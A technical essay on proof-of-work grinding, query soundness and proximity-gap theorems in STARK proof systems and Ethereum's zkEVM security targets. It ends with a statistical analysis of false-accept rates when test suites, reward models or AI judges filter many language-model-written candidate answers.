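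While fixing this, OpenVM's developers found a round missing from their earlier calculations. Before the folding starts, the verifier tests the equations at one random point outside the encoded table. OpenVM allows polynomials of degree up to just below 2^27, and a false equation between polynomials of that size can still hold at almost 2^27 points. A random point from the field therefore misses the error with probability up to about 2^-96.5, and somewhat more when the equations have a higher degree. More queries would not reduce this probability. The developers concluded that with this field they could reach 100 bits only by adding a small third puzzle before the random point, and they changed the prover, the verifier and the recursion circuit, which checks proofs inside other proofs.

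WHIR needs puzzles in more places because its verifier makes queries in every round. Arnon and colleagues attach a puzzle to each set of queries and add one before a folding challenge if the field is too small to meet the security target.

The Rust library *spongefish-pow 0.3.0*, documented on docs.rs, can attach a puzzle to challenges in a many-round protocol, though its developers call it experimental and warn against using it in production. Its source code defines difficulty as the logarithm of the expected work and accepts fractions. A designer who is 0.4 bits short, as OpenVM's were, could in principle raise a 16-bit puzzle to 16.4 bits instead of doubling the work by going to 17.

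### What the puzzle cannot replace

A proof-of-work puzzle does not make the verifier's test stricter. Compare a system with 100 query bits and one with 80 query bits and a 20-bit puzzle. An offline attacker needs about 2^100 hashes to break either one. If the verifier instead draws the positions itself and allows 1,000 attempts, the chance of a false acceptance is about 2^-90 in the first system and 2^-70 in the second, because the puzzle only delays a prover whose attempts the verifier already limits. A designer who moves a protocol from hashed challenges to a live verifier should leave the proof-of-work bits out of the error budget.

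A puzzle also does little to compensate for a small field. Facebook's published tests for Winterfell 0.8.0 include a setting with 85 queries, blowup 8 and a 20-bit puzzle, for a table of 2^18 rows. With challenges from a field of about 2^128 elements, the library estimates 67 proven bits. With a field of about 2^192 elements and everything else unchanged, it estimates 128. The folding rounds limit security in the smaller field, and the puzzle adds its 20 bits only to the query round.

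A puzzle before the folding challenges can make up for a few missing bits of security, but not for a field that is much too small. If OpenVM drew its challenges from a field of 2^92.6 elements instead of 2^123.5, the folding phase would have about 53 bits of security in the same worst case, and the designers would need a 48-bit puzzle to reach 100. The graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second would take almost eight hours to solve that puzzle for a single challenge.

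A proof-of-work puzzle cannot make up for short digests. With 160-bit digests, an attacker finds a collision after about 2^80 hashes. The attacker can search for collisions before starting the proof and then solve the puzzle once, so a 20-bit puzzle only raises the work from about 2^80 hashes to 2^80 + 2^20. This is why the security of a Winterfell proof is limited to the collision resistance of its hash function, whatever the number of queries and proof-of-work bits (docs.rs).

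### Attackers with specialised hardware

The honest prover may solve its puzzle on an ordinary processor, while an attacker might build chips for the job. At a million hashes a second, a 20-bit puzzle takes an honest prover about a second. A network as fast as Bitcoin's could solve about 10^15 of them in that time, and at mining prices each would cost less than a trillionth of a dollar. The gap also widens over the years. Galbraith's *Security levels in cryptography* put Bitcoin's rate at about 2^66.7 hashes a second, and it's now about 2^69.8, more than eight times as fast. The same puzzle therefore gives about three bits less protection against an attacker with the same share of the world's hashing power.

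The objection applies to query bits as well, though. An offline attacker needs 2^100 hashes against either of the two systems compared above, and faster chips lower the cost of both attacks equally. At mining prices, each attack costs about $380 billion. Hashing chips may have an advantage against the puzzle that is larger by a small constant factor, because checking a hash for leading zeros is simpler than deriving a hundred positions and checking each against a list of errors. An attacker would also need chips built for the system's hash function. Recursive proofs in Plonky3, for example, use Poseidon2, which takes little computation to verify inside another proof, and Bitcoin's chips can't compute it.

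Winterfell's developers were still cautious about relying on the puzzle. In version 0.8.0, the conjectured estimate counts the proof-of-work bits only if the queries alone provide at least 80. With blowup 2, a 20-bit puzzle and a large enough field and hash, 79 queries give an estimate of 78 bits, because the library ignores the puzzle and subtracts one bit for other errors. One more query raises the estimate to 99 bits, although the attacker's actual work does not increase by a factor of two million. The rule is a policy to stop users from reaching a high estimate with few queries and a large puzzle.

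Under the rule, an attacker would have to try about 2^80 sets of positions even if solving the puzzles took no work, assuming the conjecture holds. That would cost around $360,000 at mining prices, so this minimum protects small applications better than it protects a blockchain with billions in deposits. The library's proven estimate has no such minimum and adds the puzzle bits to the query bits even when there are few query bits.

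### Quantum search

A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could solve a g-bit puzzle with about 2^(g/2) hash evaluations, or about a thousand for g = 20. Cojocaru and colleagues proved a matching limit on the speedup while studying Bitcoin. In their security condition, each quantum evaluation counts as roughly p^(-1/2) ordinary hashes, where p is the probability that a single ordinary hash solves the puzzle. For a 20-bit puzzle, this is also about a thousand.

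A quantum attacker on a STARK could search directly for a nonce that both passes the puzzle and gives favourable positions, instead of solving the puzzles one by one. In the system with 80 query bits and a 20-bit puzzle, a nonce does both with probability 2^-100. By Don and colleagues' bound for Grover searches, success would take about 2^50 evaluations. Quantum search thus halves the query bits as well as the puzzle bits, and a system with 100 query bits and no puzzle would also drop to 50 bits.

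Designers can compensate for a quantum attacker more easily by adding queries than by making the puzzle harder. To make the attacker do 2^100 evaluations, they need 200 bits in total. Doubling the queries roughly doubles that part of the proof, but doubling the puzzle from 20 to 40 bits would multiply the work by about a million for the honest prover, who has only ordinary computers. So a designer would keep the puzzle near 20 bits and raise the queries from 80 bits to 180, which would reduce the puzzle's share of the total from a fifth to a tenth.

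### Honest provers on a deadline

Proof of work makes honest provers do extra hashing, which they would avoid if the verifier made more queries instead, and some of them have little time. According to Kadianakis, systems could prove 99% of Ethereum blocks in under ten seconds by December 2025. They split the work into many proofs and then prove that those proofs are valid. If a block needed 1,000 proofs with a 20-bit puzzle each, the provers would have to compute about a billion extra hashes. That would take a tenth of a second at ten billion hashes a second, but over 17 minutes on a single machine at a million a second.

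The time also varies from proof to proof. A puzzle that takes a second on average takes more than 4.6 seconds in one case out of a hundred, and more than 6.9 seconds in one out of a thousand. A prover that must finish within ten seconds has to plan for the slow cases. Replacing the 20-bit puzzle with sixteen 16-bit puzzles would make the time vary less and keep the average number of hashes the same. But it would weaken the defence, because a cheating prover could keep fifteen of the solutions, redo only the last, and get new query positions with 2^16 hashes instead of 2^20.

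Honest provers can shorten the wait by adding machines, because each can try different nonces. Ten machines cut both the average wait and the unusually long waits by a factor of ten. The extra work may be worthwhile for Ethereum, whose foundation has set targets that limit final proofs to 600 KiB at 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026, and to 300 KiB at 128 bits by the end of that year. Kadianakis lists "a bit of grinding" among the techniques that could make both possible.

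## The parameters of deployed STARKs

The Ethereum Foundation's targets of 100 and 128 bits of proven security are hard to meet because many developers chose their settings by assuming a conjecture about error-correcting codes. Between November 2025 and November 2026, mathematicians disproved the strongest form of the conjecture, then proved most of what it had implied for some fields. These proofs do not yet give usable numbers.

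### What one query is worth

Each FRI query adds at least −log2(1 − δ) bits of security, where δ is the distance the designer sets for the analysis. A larger δ increases the bits per query but makes it harder to prove a proximity gap, the guarantee that folding rarely brings distant data within δ of a low-degree polynomial.

Unique decoding, the most cautious choice, sets δ at (1 − ρ)/2, about half the smallest distance between two low-degree polynomials. A query then misses with probability (1 + ρ)/2. At rate 1/2 this probability is 3/4, so each query adds 0.415 bits of soundness. Even at a very low rate, a query adds less than one bit.

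The Johnson bound allows δ up to almost 1 − √ρ. Several polynomials can lie that close to the same data, but theorems limit how many. Each query misses with probability about √ρ, so it adds about ½ log2(1/ρ) bits of soundness.

Under the old conjecture, δ could go almost to 1 − ρ, a limit called capacity, and each query added log2(1/ρ) bits of soundness. A query cannot add more, because a cheating prover can pick any ρN positions of its bad data and find a low-degree polynomial that matches the data at all of them. Each query then lands on a matching position with probability ρ. The conjecture in effect assumed that no attack does much better than this one.

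| Rate | Bits per query, unique decoding | Johnson bound | Old conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.415 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.678 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 0.830 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 0.913 | 2 | 4 |

The distance δ appears only in the analysis, not in the prover's or verifier's program, so one system can have several security figures. The Ethereum Foundation's *soundcalc* calculates these figures for zkEVMs, systems that prove that Ethereum transactions were executed correctly. It gives one figure for unique decoding and another for the Johnson bound. For reference, it also gives an estimate based on the best known attack, using a conjecture from the ethSTARK documentation.

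### A 100-bit setting with 53 proven bits

A system with rate 1/2, 84 queries and a 16-bit proof-of-work puzzle has 84 + 16 = 100 bits of security under the old conjecture. The Johnson bound gives at most 42 + 16 = 58 bits, and unique decoding gives 34.9 + 16 = 50.9.

The system cannot quite reach 58 because δ has to stay a little below 1 − √ρ. In the bound Block and Tiwari used, each query has a miss probability of √ρ × (1 + 1/(2m)). Raising m brings this closer to √ρ but increases the folding error in proportion to (m + ½)^7. Suppose the encoded table has 2^22 positions and the challenges come from a field of about 2^124 elements, which designers get by combining four 31-bit numbers into one.

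| m | Bits in the folding rounds | Bits from queries and puzzle | Security of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 13 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| 30 | 45.6 | 56.0 | 45.6 |

The best value is m = 13, where the folding and query errors are nearly equal. It gives 53 bits of soundness, only 2.5 more than unique decoding. With unique decoding, the folding error is about 2^22/2^124 = 2^-102, so the queries alone limit soundness.

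Theorems from late 2025 lowered the folding error near the Johnson bound from order N² to order N, where N is the number of encoded positions. With the new bound, if the error still grew as (m + ½)^7, the designer could raise m to about 80 and reach 57 bits. A field of 2^155 elements, each made from five 31-bit numbers, would help about as much under the older bound. Neither change can lift the system past 58 bits. Going further would require more queries, a lower rate or a harder puzzle.

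### Settings in use

The table applies the three counts to the query rounds of five systems. The Johnson column gives the limit for very large m, so a full calculation gives a lower value.

| System | Date or version | Setting | Old conjecture | Johnson limit | Unique decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethSTARK, sample file | Documented 2021 | Rate 1/4, 30 queries, 20-bit puzzle | 80 | 50 | 40 |
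| RISC Zero | May 2024 | Rate 1/4, 50 queries, no puzzle counted | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Miden, 128-bit setting | May 2024 | Rate 1/16, 27 queries, 21-bit puzzle | 129 | 75 | 45 |
| SP1 | After the attacks on the conjectures | Queries for 100 conjectured bits, 16-bit puzzle | 116 | 66 | Depends on the rate |
| OpenVM | Version 1.5.0 | Rate 1/2, 193 queries, 20-bit puzzle | 213 | 116 | 100 |

ethSTARK is StarkWare's demonstration system, and its designers intended it to support up to 80 bits. The proven figures that Block and Tiwari calculated for RISC Zero and Miden in 2024 are well below the Johnson limits in the table, because they used m = 3. A larger m would have narrowed the gap for as long as the folding rounds allowed it.

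SP1 and OpenVM both build on the Plonky3 library, but their developers count security bits differently. Succinct claims 100 bits for SP1 under the old conjecture, without counting the puzzle. OpenVM's 100 bits rely on unique decoding and include the puzzle.

The next table gives the number of queries needed with a 16-bit puzzle, assuming that no other part of the system is weaker.

| Rate | Target bits | Old conjecture | Johnson limit | Unique decoding |
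|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 84 | 168 | 203 |
| 1/2 | 128 | 112 | 224 | 270 |
| 1/16 | 100 | 21 | 42 | 93 |
| 1/16 | 128 | 28 | 56 | 123 |

If each query adds up to 2.9 KiB, as in the WHIR comparison, 224 queries at rate 1/2 would make a proof of up to 650 KiB, more than twice the Ethereum Foundation's proof-size limit for 128-bit security. Lowering the rate to 1/16 cuts the number of queries by three quarters, but the prover must encode and hash eight times as much data.

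### The conjecture fails near capacity

Nearly all hash-based proof systems in production rely on proximity gaps, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026), which announces a contest to raise a machine-checked security bound. The codes are Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at N points. Each encoded column of a STARK is such a codeword.

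In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved three conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, all of which extended up to capacity. The first was the correlated-agreement version of the proximity-gap conjecture of Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Ishai, Kopparty and Saraf. The second was WHIR's stronger version, and the third concerned how many low-degree polynomials can lie close to the same data.

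*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simple counterexample for multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, which many STARKs use as evaluation points. The distance in the counterexample is 1 − ρ − η, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. The paper constructed two columns of data, f and g, for which f + αg lies within this distance of a low-degree polynomial for many values of α but not for all. The number of these values is at least exponential in 1/η, so halving η, the gap to capacity, squares this lower bound. A cheating prover that gets one of these values of α can continue as if its data were good.

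A designer can respond by staying below capacity by some margin. For N = 2^20, 1/log2 N is 0.05. If that were a safe margin, a query at rate 1/2 would miss with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5 and contribute 0.86 bits instead of 1. The 84-query setting would fall from 100 bits to 88. The margin actually needed depends on constants that the asymptotic statement does not specify, and Kadianakis warned in December 2025 that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80.

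### September 2026: a proof up to any fixed distance below capacity

The counterexamples left open a wide region between the Johnson bound and capacity. At rate 1/2, δ is 0.29 at the Johnson bound and 0.5 at capacity. Through its Proximity Prize, the Ethereum Foundation offered $1 million for proving or disproving conjectures in this area, according to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026). The goal is to find the largest distance at which the error stays below a target such as 2^-128, for rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

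*Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) describes a large crowd-sourced effort that followed, which led to two breakthroughs, both with the help of AI. The first concerns list decoding, the problem of finding every low-degree polynomial that agrees with given data on at least A of the N positions.

The older method, due to Sudan and Guruswami, shows where the Johnson bound comes from. It finds a nonzero polynomial Q(X, Y) such that Q(X, f(X)) = 0 for every low-degree polynomial f close to the data, then recovers each f by factoring Q. The coefficients of Q must satisfy a system of linear equations. Each of the N positions imposes about s²/2 equations, where s is an adjustable parameter, so there are about Ns²/2 in all. If f has k = ρN coefficients and agrees with the data in at least A positions, Q can have about s²A²/(2k) coefficients. A nonzero Q must exist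 if it has more coefficients than there are equations, which happens when A² > kN. This is equivalent to A/N > √ρ, so the data may differ from f at a fraction of up to about 1 − √ρ of the positions.

*Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) gets past this limit by giving Q extra variables that stand for the derivatives of f. The data contain the values of f but not of its derivatives, so the method uses a Taylor expansion, which relates the value of f at one point to its derivatives nearby. With that relation and a careful choice of which terms Q may contain, Q has more coefficients than there are equations whenever A exceeds k by any fixed percentage. The condition Q = 0 is then a differential equation, and a method that Kopparty had developed for a related code finds all its low-degree solutions.

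*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended the technique to proximity gaps almost immediately. For any margin γ > 0, if the prime field and N are large enough, at most N^C challenges are lucky at distance 1 − ρ − γ, where C depends only on γ. The folding error is therefore at most N^C/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Jeronimo calls the exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro crucial to the main results.

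The theorem does not conflict with the counterexamples, because their margin shrinks as N grows while γ stays fixed. The margin in Krachun and colleagues' construction eventually falls below any given γ.

### Why the theorem gives no bits yet

The exponent C is the difficulty for a designer. Jeronimo's count of lucky challenges includes a factor that can grow to N^(r+1), where r is the highest derivative in Q. If four derivatives were enough and N were 2^20, this factor alone would be 2^100, leaving at most 24 bits for the folding rounds in a field of 2^124 elements. A margin γ closer to zero requires more derivatives, and each additional one could remove another 20 bits. Reaching 100 bits in this field would require C to be at most 1.2.

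A much larger field could make up for the loss, but every challenge and folded value would take more space in the proof and more work to compute. With C = 10 and N = 2^20, a folding error of 2^-128 would require a field of about 2^328 elements.

The theorem also holds only above a minimum length that depends on γ. Jeronimo does not claim a competitive exponent or a useful guarantee for any particular small length. The constants can be computed with these methods, but nobody has optimized them. The theorem also does not give the largest safe distance, which the prize asks for.

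The proof also covers the kind of field that deployed systems use, an extension of a smaller prime field, provided that the prime exceeds both the degree of the polynomials and a constant that depends on γ. The 31-bit primes in STARK libraries are larger than the degrees these systems use, which stay below 2^27 in OpenVM, for example. A sharper version of the argument could therefore raise their bits of proven security without any change to the code.

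Other results go less far beyond the Johnson bound but have smaller exponents. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Dao, Kominers and Thaler that gives an error of order N²/(|F|η⁴) at a distance slightly beyond the Johnson bound, where η is again a margin. For N = 2^20, a field of 2^124 elements and η = 0.02, this is about 2^-61 before any constant factor. That would be a nontrivial bound, but a 100-bit target would require a larger field.

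*Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) shows with a fully concrete bound that, for polynomials with 2^18 coefficients, the error stays below 2^-128 at the first whole number of differing positions beyond the Johnson bound, for all four of the prize's rates. At rate 1/2, though, one extra position out of 2^19 adds less than a thousandth of a bit of soundness to 84 queries.

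### Binary fields behave differently

Some newer proof systems compute in binary fields, where adding a number to itself gives zero. The hope of reaching capacity fails in these fields, and the gap does not shrink as N grows. Zhu (2026) proved in *Superpolynomial Lists for Reed-Solomon Codes over Binary Extension Fields* that at every rate there is a fixed distance below capacity at which the number of nearby low-degree polynomials grows faster than any power of N.

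The construction starts from the square-root function on a binary field, where every element has exactly one square root. A polynomial p of degree D/2 agrees with this function wherever p(x)² = x. This equation has degree D, so they agree on at most D points. Zhu showed that a great many polynomials reach this maximum when D is close to half the field size N. These polynomials have degree close to N/4 and agree with the square-root function on close to half of the field. For a field with 2^h elements, the base-2 logarithm of their number grows like h²/8. With h = 24, this leading term gives 2^72 polynomials, although lower-order terms reduce the count.

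At rate 1/4, the Johnson bound also requires agreement on √(1/4) = 1/2 of the positions. So at this rate, no general guarantee of short lists can extend a fixed distance past the Johnson bound for codes that use every element of a binary field as an evaluation point. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) also shows limits on list decoding beyond the Johnson bound for fields of small characteristic, which include binary fields.

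A long list of nearby polynomials does not by itself break a proof system, and Zhu makes no claim about any particular system. But the folding guarantee fails too. According to Chiesa and colleagues, Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng rule out a general error bound of the form "a power of N, divided by the field size" beyond the Johnson bound for the evaluation points that binary systems commonly use. A designer working in a binary field should therefore treat the Johnson bound as the limit for a general proof. A designer working in a large prime field has good reason to expect a better limit.

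### Losing bits to the length of the table

A better theorem about distance would not remove the factor N from the folding error. Chiesa and colleagues estimate that many practical systems lose 20 to 30 bits of security to this factor, which designers recover with a larger field or more proof of work. They proved that when the verifier combines two columns as f + αg with a random number α, the worst-case error near the Johnson bound is at least of order N/|F|. For N = 2^22 positions and a field of 2^124 elements, that ratio is 2^-102, so a proven 128 bits would require a puzzle of about 26 bits before each folding challenge of that size, even if the queries added no error.

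In their remedy, the verifier draws two random numbers α and β, and the prover combines the columns as f(x) + (α + βx)·g(x), so the multiplier varies with the position x.

A table shows why this helps. It has a column for each position x, a row for each field element z, and the entry f(x) + z·g(x) in each cell. The old combination reads one of the |F| rows, and a prover that makes one row lucky constrains only a tiny part of the table. The new combination reads one of |F|² slanted lines. If the same share of these, 1/|F|, were lucky, there would be |F| lucky lines, which typically cover a constant fraction of the table. That many lucky lines would force f and g to be close to low-degree polynomials.

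The new error is of order 1/|F| + N²/|F|². For a binary field of 2^128 elements, N = 2^20, rate 1/4 and a margin of 0.05 from the Johnson bound, it is about 2^-122. The bound for the old combination is 2^-108 even under unique decoding. The guarantee on where f and g agree with their polynomials is weaker by one position, which loses less than 0.00036 bits for 128 queries at N = 2^20. Chiesa and colleagues also give a small example protocol with 2^14 positions and 160 queries. To reach 128 bits, it needs a field of 2^136 elements instead of 2^160, and it sends 68 KiB of response data instead of 80 KiB.

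The theorem holds in every finite field, so it is especially useful for binary systems that cannot go far beyond the Johnson bound. For Flock, whose field has 2^128 elements, a puzzle of three to five bits per folding challenge would bring each round's error below 2^-128. Unlike a better analysis of the existing protocol, this change requires new prover and verifier code.

The researchers asked ChatGPT 6 Astra for an improved result about these combinations, and it proved the main theorem. They then formalized the proof in Lean to check it.

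### Counting proven bits or the best known attack

Kadianakis argues that the only reasonable course for Ethereum is to count only proven bits of security. Each conjecture that fails lowers the security level by some bits, and an operator cannot know which will fail next. A forged proof would also do unusually large damage, because an attacker could create tokens from nothing or take other people's funds in a system that would protect hundreds of billions of dollars.

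Others measure security by the work the best known attack requires. A proven figure is only a lower bound, and no published attack breaks the 84-query setting with anywhere near as few as 2^53 hashes. Relying on proven bits alone roughly doubles the number of queries, which means more work for every honest prover and verifier.

This position is also easier to defend for soundness than for secrecy. Someone who records encrypted messages today can decrypt them after a breakthrough in ten years, but a forged proof is useful only if a verifier accepts it. An operator who learns of a new attack can therefore add queries, and the proofs the verifier accepted earlier do no new harm. This works only if the operator learns of the attack before anyone uses it and can update the verifier quickly, and an attacker who finds a way to forge proofs has good reason to keep it secret.

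The true security lies between the two figures. New theorems raise the lower, proven figure, and new attacks reduce the upper one. For systems over large primes, the September theorem suggests that the true security is nearer the upper figure when tables are very long, which supports a weakened form of the conjecture. The theorem implies little about a table of 2^22 positions. For binary fields, the evidence favors the lower figure, since counterexamples begin well short of capacity, and at rate 1/4 almost at the Johnson bound.

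The proof of the weaker version came only ten months after the disproof of the strongest conjectures, and AI systems contributed to it. That speed makes a security figure based on the best known attack less dependable over the life of a blockchain. It also makes it more likely that each proven bit of security will eventually require fewer queries, so an operator who adopts proven security now may be able to remove some of the extra queries later.

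### The Ethereum milestones and the parts outside the formula

The Ethereum Foundation adopted the stricter position. It asked zkEVM teams to describe all their circuits in soundcalc by the end of February 2026, before the 100-bit milestone in May. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the 128-bit deadline from the end of the year to early December to leave time for review before the holidays.

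Of the systems in the table of settings, only OpenVM's queries reach 100 bits under a proven analysis. The milestone requirements cover the whole system, so the query figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a team meets them. A zkEVM has to prove each segment of a block's execution, combine the proofs, and show that values passed between segments match. Each step has its own soundness error, and an attacker who can forge any one step can forge a proof of the block.

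Khovratovich and colleagues therefore extended soundcalc to lookup arguments, which check that every value in one column appears in a given table. They also asked teams to describe their systems in writing in three stages. The first, due on 1 May, covered segments and recursion, and the second, due on 1 September, covered memory and the reading of program instructions. For the last, due on 1 December, teams had to sketch a proof that the combined system is sound, and a team could fail this part even if it had chosen enough queries for 128 bits.

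A programming mistake can also eliminate security, whatever the parameters. In *ZKsync Airbender Security*, the security firm Veridise reports finding three critical soundness bugs, which have since been fixed, in the STARK-based prover for the ZKsync network. Formal verification covered 21 of 26 circuits in that examination.

OpenVM had a bug of this kind in a library for pairings, an operation that some cryptographic checks inside a proved program rely on. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their AI auditing tool found it. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking that it belonged to the required smaller field, so a malicious prover could make any pairing equation appear true. The proof system itself was sound, and the bug affected only programs that used the library. A forger attacking those programs needed no grinding, despite the 193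 queries and three sets of puzzles. OpenVM's developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

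## Many AI-written candidates against a fallible checker

A language model can write a thousand programs or proofs for one problem, and a checker then has to pick out the correct ones. The checker is usually a test suite, a model that scores answers, or another language model that judges each candidate. It acts as the verifier, and each candidate is an attempt. FRI has a theorem that bounds how often its verifier accepts something false, but these checkers don't, so developers have to run them on candidates already known to be wrong and count how many are accepted.

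### Why a measured rate is not a soundness error

The false-accept rate f is the share of wrong candidates in a test set that the checker accepts. If it accepts 10 out of 1,000, f is 1%. The soundness error ε is the worst case over all provers, and for the same checker it may be 100%. A deterministic checker accepts those ten candidates every time, so a prover that has found one of them can submit it and always succeed. Every finite test suite has this weakness, because a program that stores the right output for each test input passes all the tests and can be wrong on every other input.

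A value of f therefore describes a checker together with a source of candidates. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems whose original tests miss some errors, and HumanEval+ adds more tests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) counted the programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f rose with the model's success rate on a single try (rank correlation 0.97), which confirms a 2024 finding by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan.

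A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only in rare cases the tests omit. All 17 models are now old, but the same thing should happen whenever a developer upgrades the model without changing the tests.

A checker that gives scores is easier to adapt to a new model than a pass/fail test suite, because it has a passing score to reset. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 reward models, which score answers. With a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

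### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

A user who receives an accepted answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and f alone does not determine this. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and c the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts. Take 100,000 candidates with p = 10%, c = 90% and f = 1%. The checker accepts 9,000 of the 10,000 correct candidates and 900 of the 90,000 wrong ones, so 900 of the 9,900 accepted answers are wrong, or 9%. In general, the wrong share is

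(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pc).

If only 0.1% of the candidates are correct, the same checker accepts 90 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. The checker's error rates are unchanged, but there are far more wrong candidates for every correct one.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* to calculate that an expert has to read 1 + (1 − p)f/(pc) accepted candidates for each correct one.

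| Correct candidates (p) | Accepted answers that are wrong | Accepted answers to read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 52% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 12.1 |

Small values of p are realistic for difficult work. *LemmaBench* (2026), which takes its problems from new research papers, found that models proved 7% to 12.3% of 240 lemmas. At these values of p, with f = 1% and c = 90%, 7% to 13% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Newer models prove more of the same lemmas, but people also give them harder problems.

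If no correct answer exists, p is zero and every accepted answer is wrong. By the formula for repeated attempts, a checker with f = 1% has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong candidates if its mistakes are independent. A system that keeps sampling until something passes will therefore usually produce a "solution" to an impossible problem within a few hundred tries.

Averages over many problems hide this effect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving those in the other half, so p is 10% on average. A system draws 100 candidates for each problem and submits a random one of those the checker accepts. On the solvable problems, about 4% of the submitted answers are wrong. On the others, the checker accepts at least one candidate 63% of the time, and every accepted candidate is wrong. Overall, 41% of the submitted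 answers are wrong, although only 9% of all accepted candidates are.

Real problem sets vary this much in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, on an average of 27% of its tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries each would have produced a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

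### Drawing more samples

The chance that at least one candidate is correct, called coverage, keeps growing as a model draws more samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, measured this on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But someone who does not know the answers has to choose one candidate, either by majority voting, which picks the most common answer, or by taking the one a reward model scores highest. The accuracy of both methods stopped improving beyond about 100 samples. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, majority voting stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

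Iyengar derived a formula for a system that submits a random accepted candidate. Let s = pc + (1 − p)f be the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. With N independent candidates for one problem, the submitted answer is correct with probability

(pc/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The factor pc/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which doesn't depend on N.

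With p = 0.1%, f = 1% and c = 90%, a hundred candidates include a correct one 9.5% of the time, and the system submits a correct answer 5.5% of the time. With a thousand candidates, these rates rise to 63% and 8.3%, and adding more candidates cannot raise the second rate above 8.3%. By the union bound, false accepts reduce the success rate by at most Nf, so the loss is small when N is small. Here the bound reaches 100% at a hundred candidates.

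With more reliable checkers, success keeps growing as the sampling budget increases. Another of Iyengar's experiments checked programs for contest problems against the contest's public tests, then used the full set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs. The public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems, but accepted many for a few. The share of unseen problems solved rose from 2.9% with a budget of about four samples from a small model to 15.3% with a budget of 256. Most of the remaining problems were never solved by any of the models.

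*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grades with human ones. A 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 256 solutions to each problem. Measured accuracy was higher under automatic grading than when people read the solutions, and the gap persisted as the number of samples changed. The share of false positives also rose with problem difficulty. A developer who judges extra sampling by automatic grades alone will overestimate how often the selected answers are sound, especially on hard problems.

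### Rechecking has a floor

Repeating a random row check reduces its error exponentially because the runs are independent, but repeating an AI judge's check may not, since the judge can miss the same subtle gap in a proof every time.

Suppose that 0.2% of wrong candidates fool the judge on every run. For a single run to have f = 1%, each of the other wrong candidates must pass with a probability of about 0.8%. If the judge rereads every candidate and accepts only those that pass all k runs, f is about 0.2% plus (0.8%)^k. The second term is below 0.01% after two runs, but more runs never reduce the 0.2%. Each run also rejects a tenth of the remaining correct candidates, if the judge's mistakes on those are independent between runs.

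| Runs that must all pass | Wrong candidates accepted | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers, p = 10% | Wrong share, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 9.1% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.206% | 81% | 2.2% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.200% | 73% | 2.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.200% | 59% | 3.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.200% | 35% | 4.9% | 85% |

Two runs give the best result in both cases. Further rechecking makes the accepted answers worse because it removes correct ones and hardly any wrong ones.

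Majority voting rejects fewer correct answers. With c = 90%, a majority of three runs accepts 97% of them, and a majority of many runs would accept nearly all. But the floor stays at 0.2%, so when p = 0.1%, two thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong even with unlimited runs.

A majority vote can also raise f, because a wrong candidate that fools most runs is almost certain to pass when there are enough votes. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers fool a judge three times out of four and the other 40% fool it one time in twenty. A single run accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote accepts closer to 60% as votes are added.

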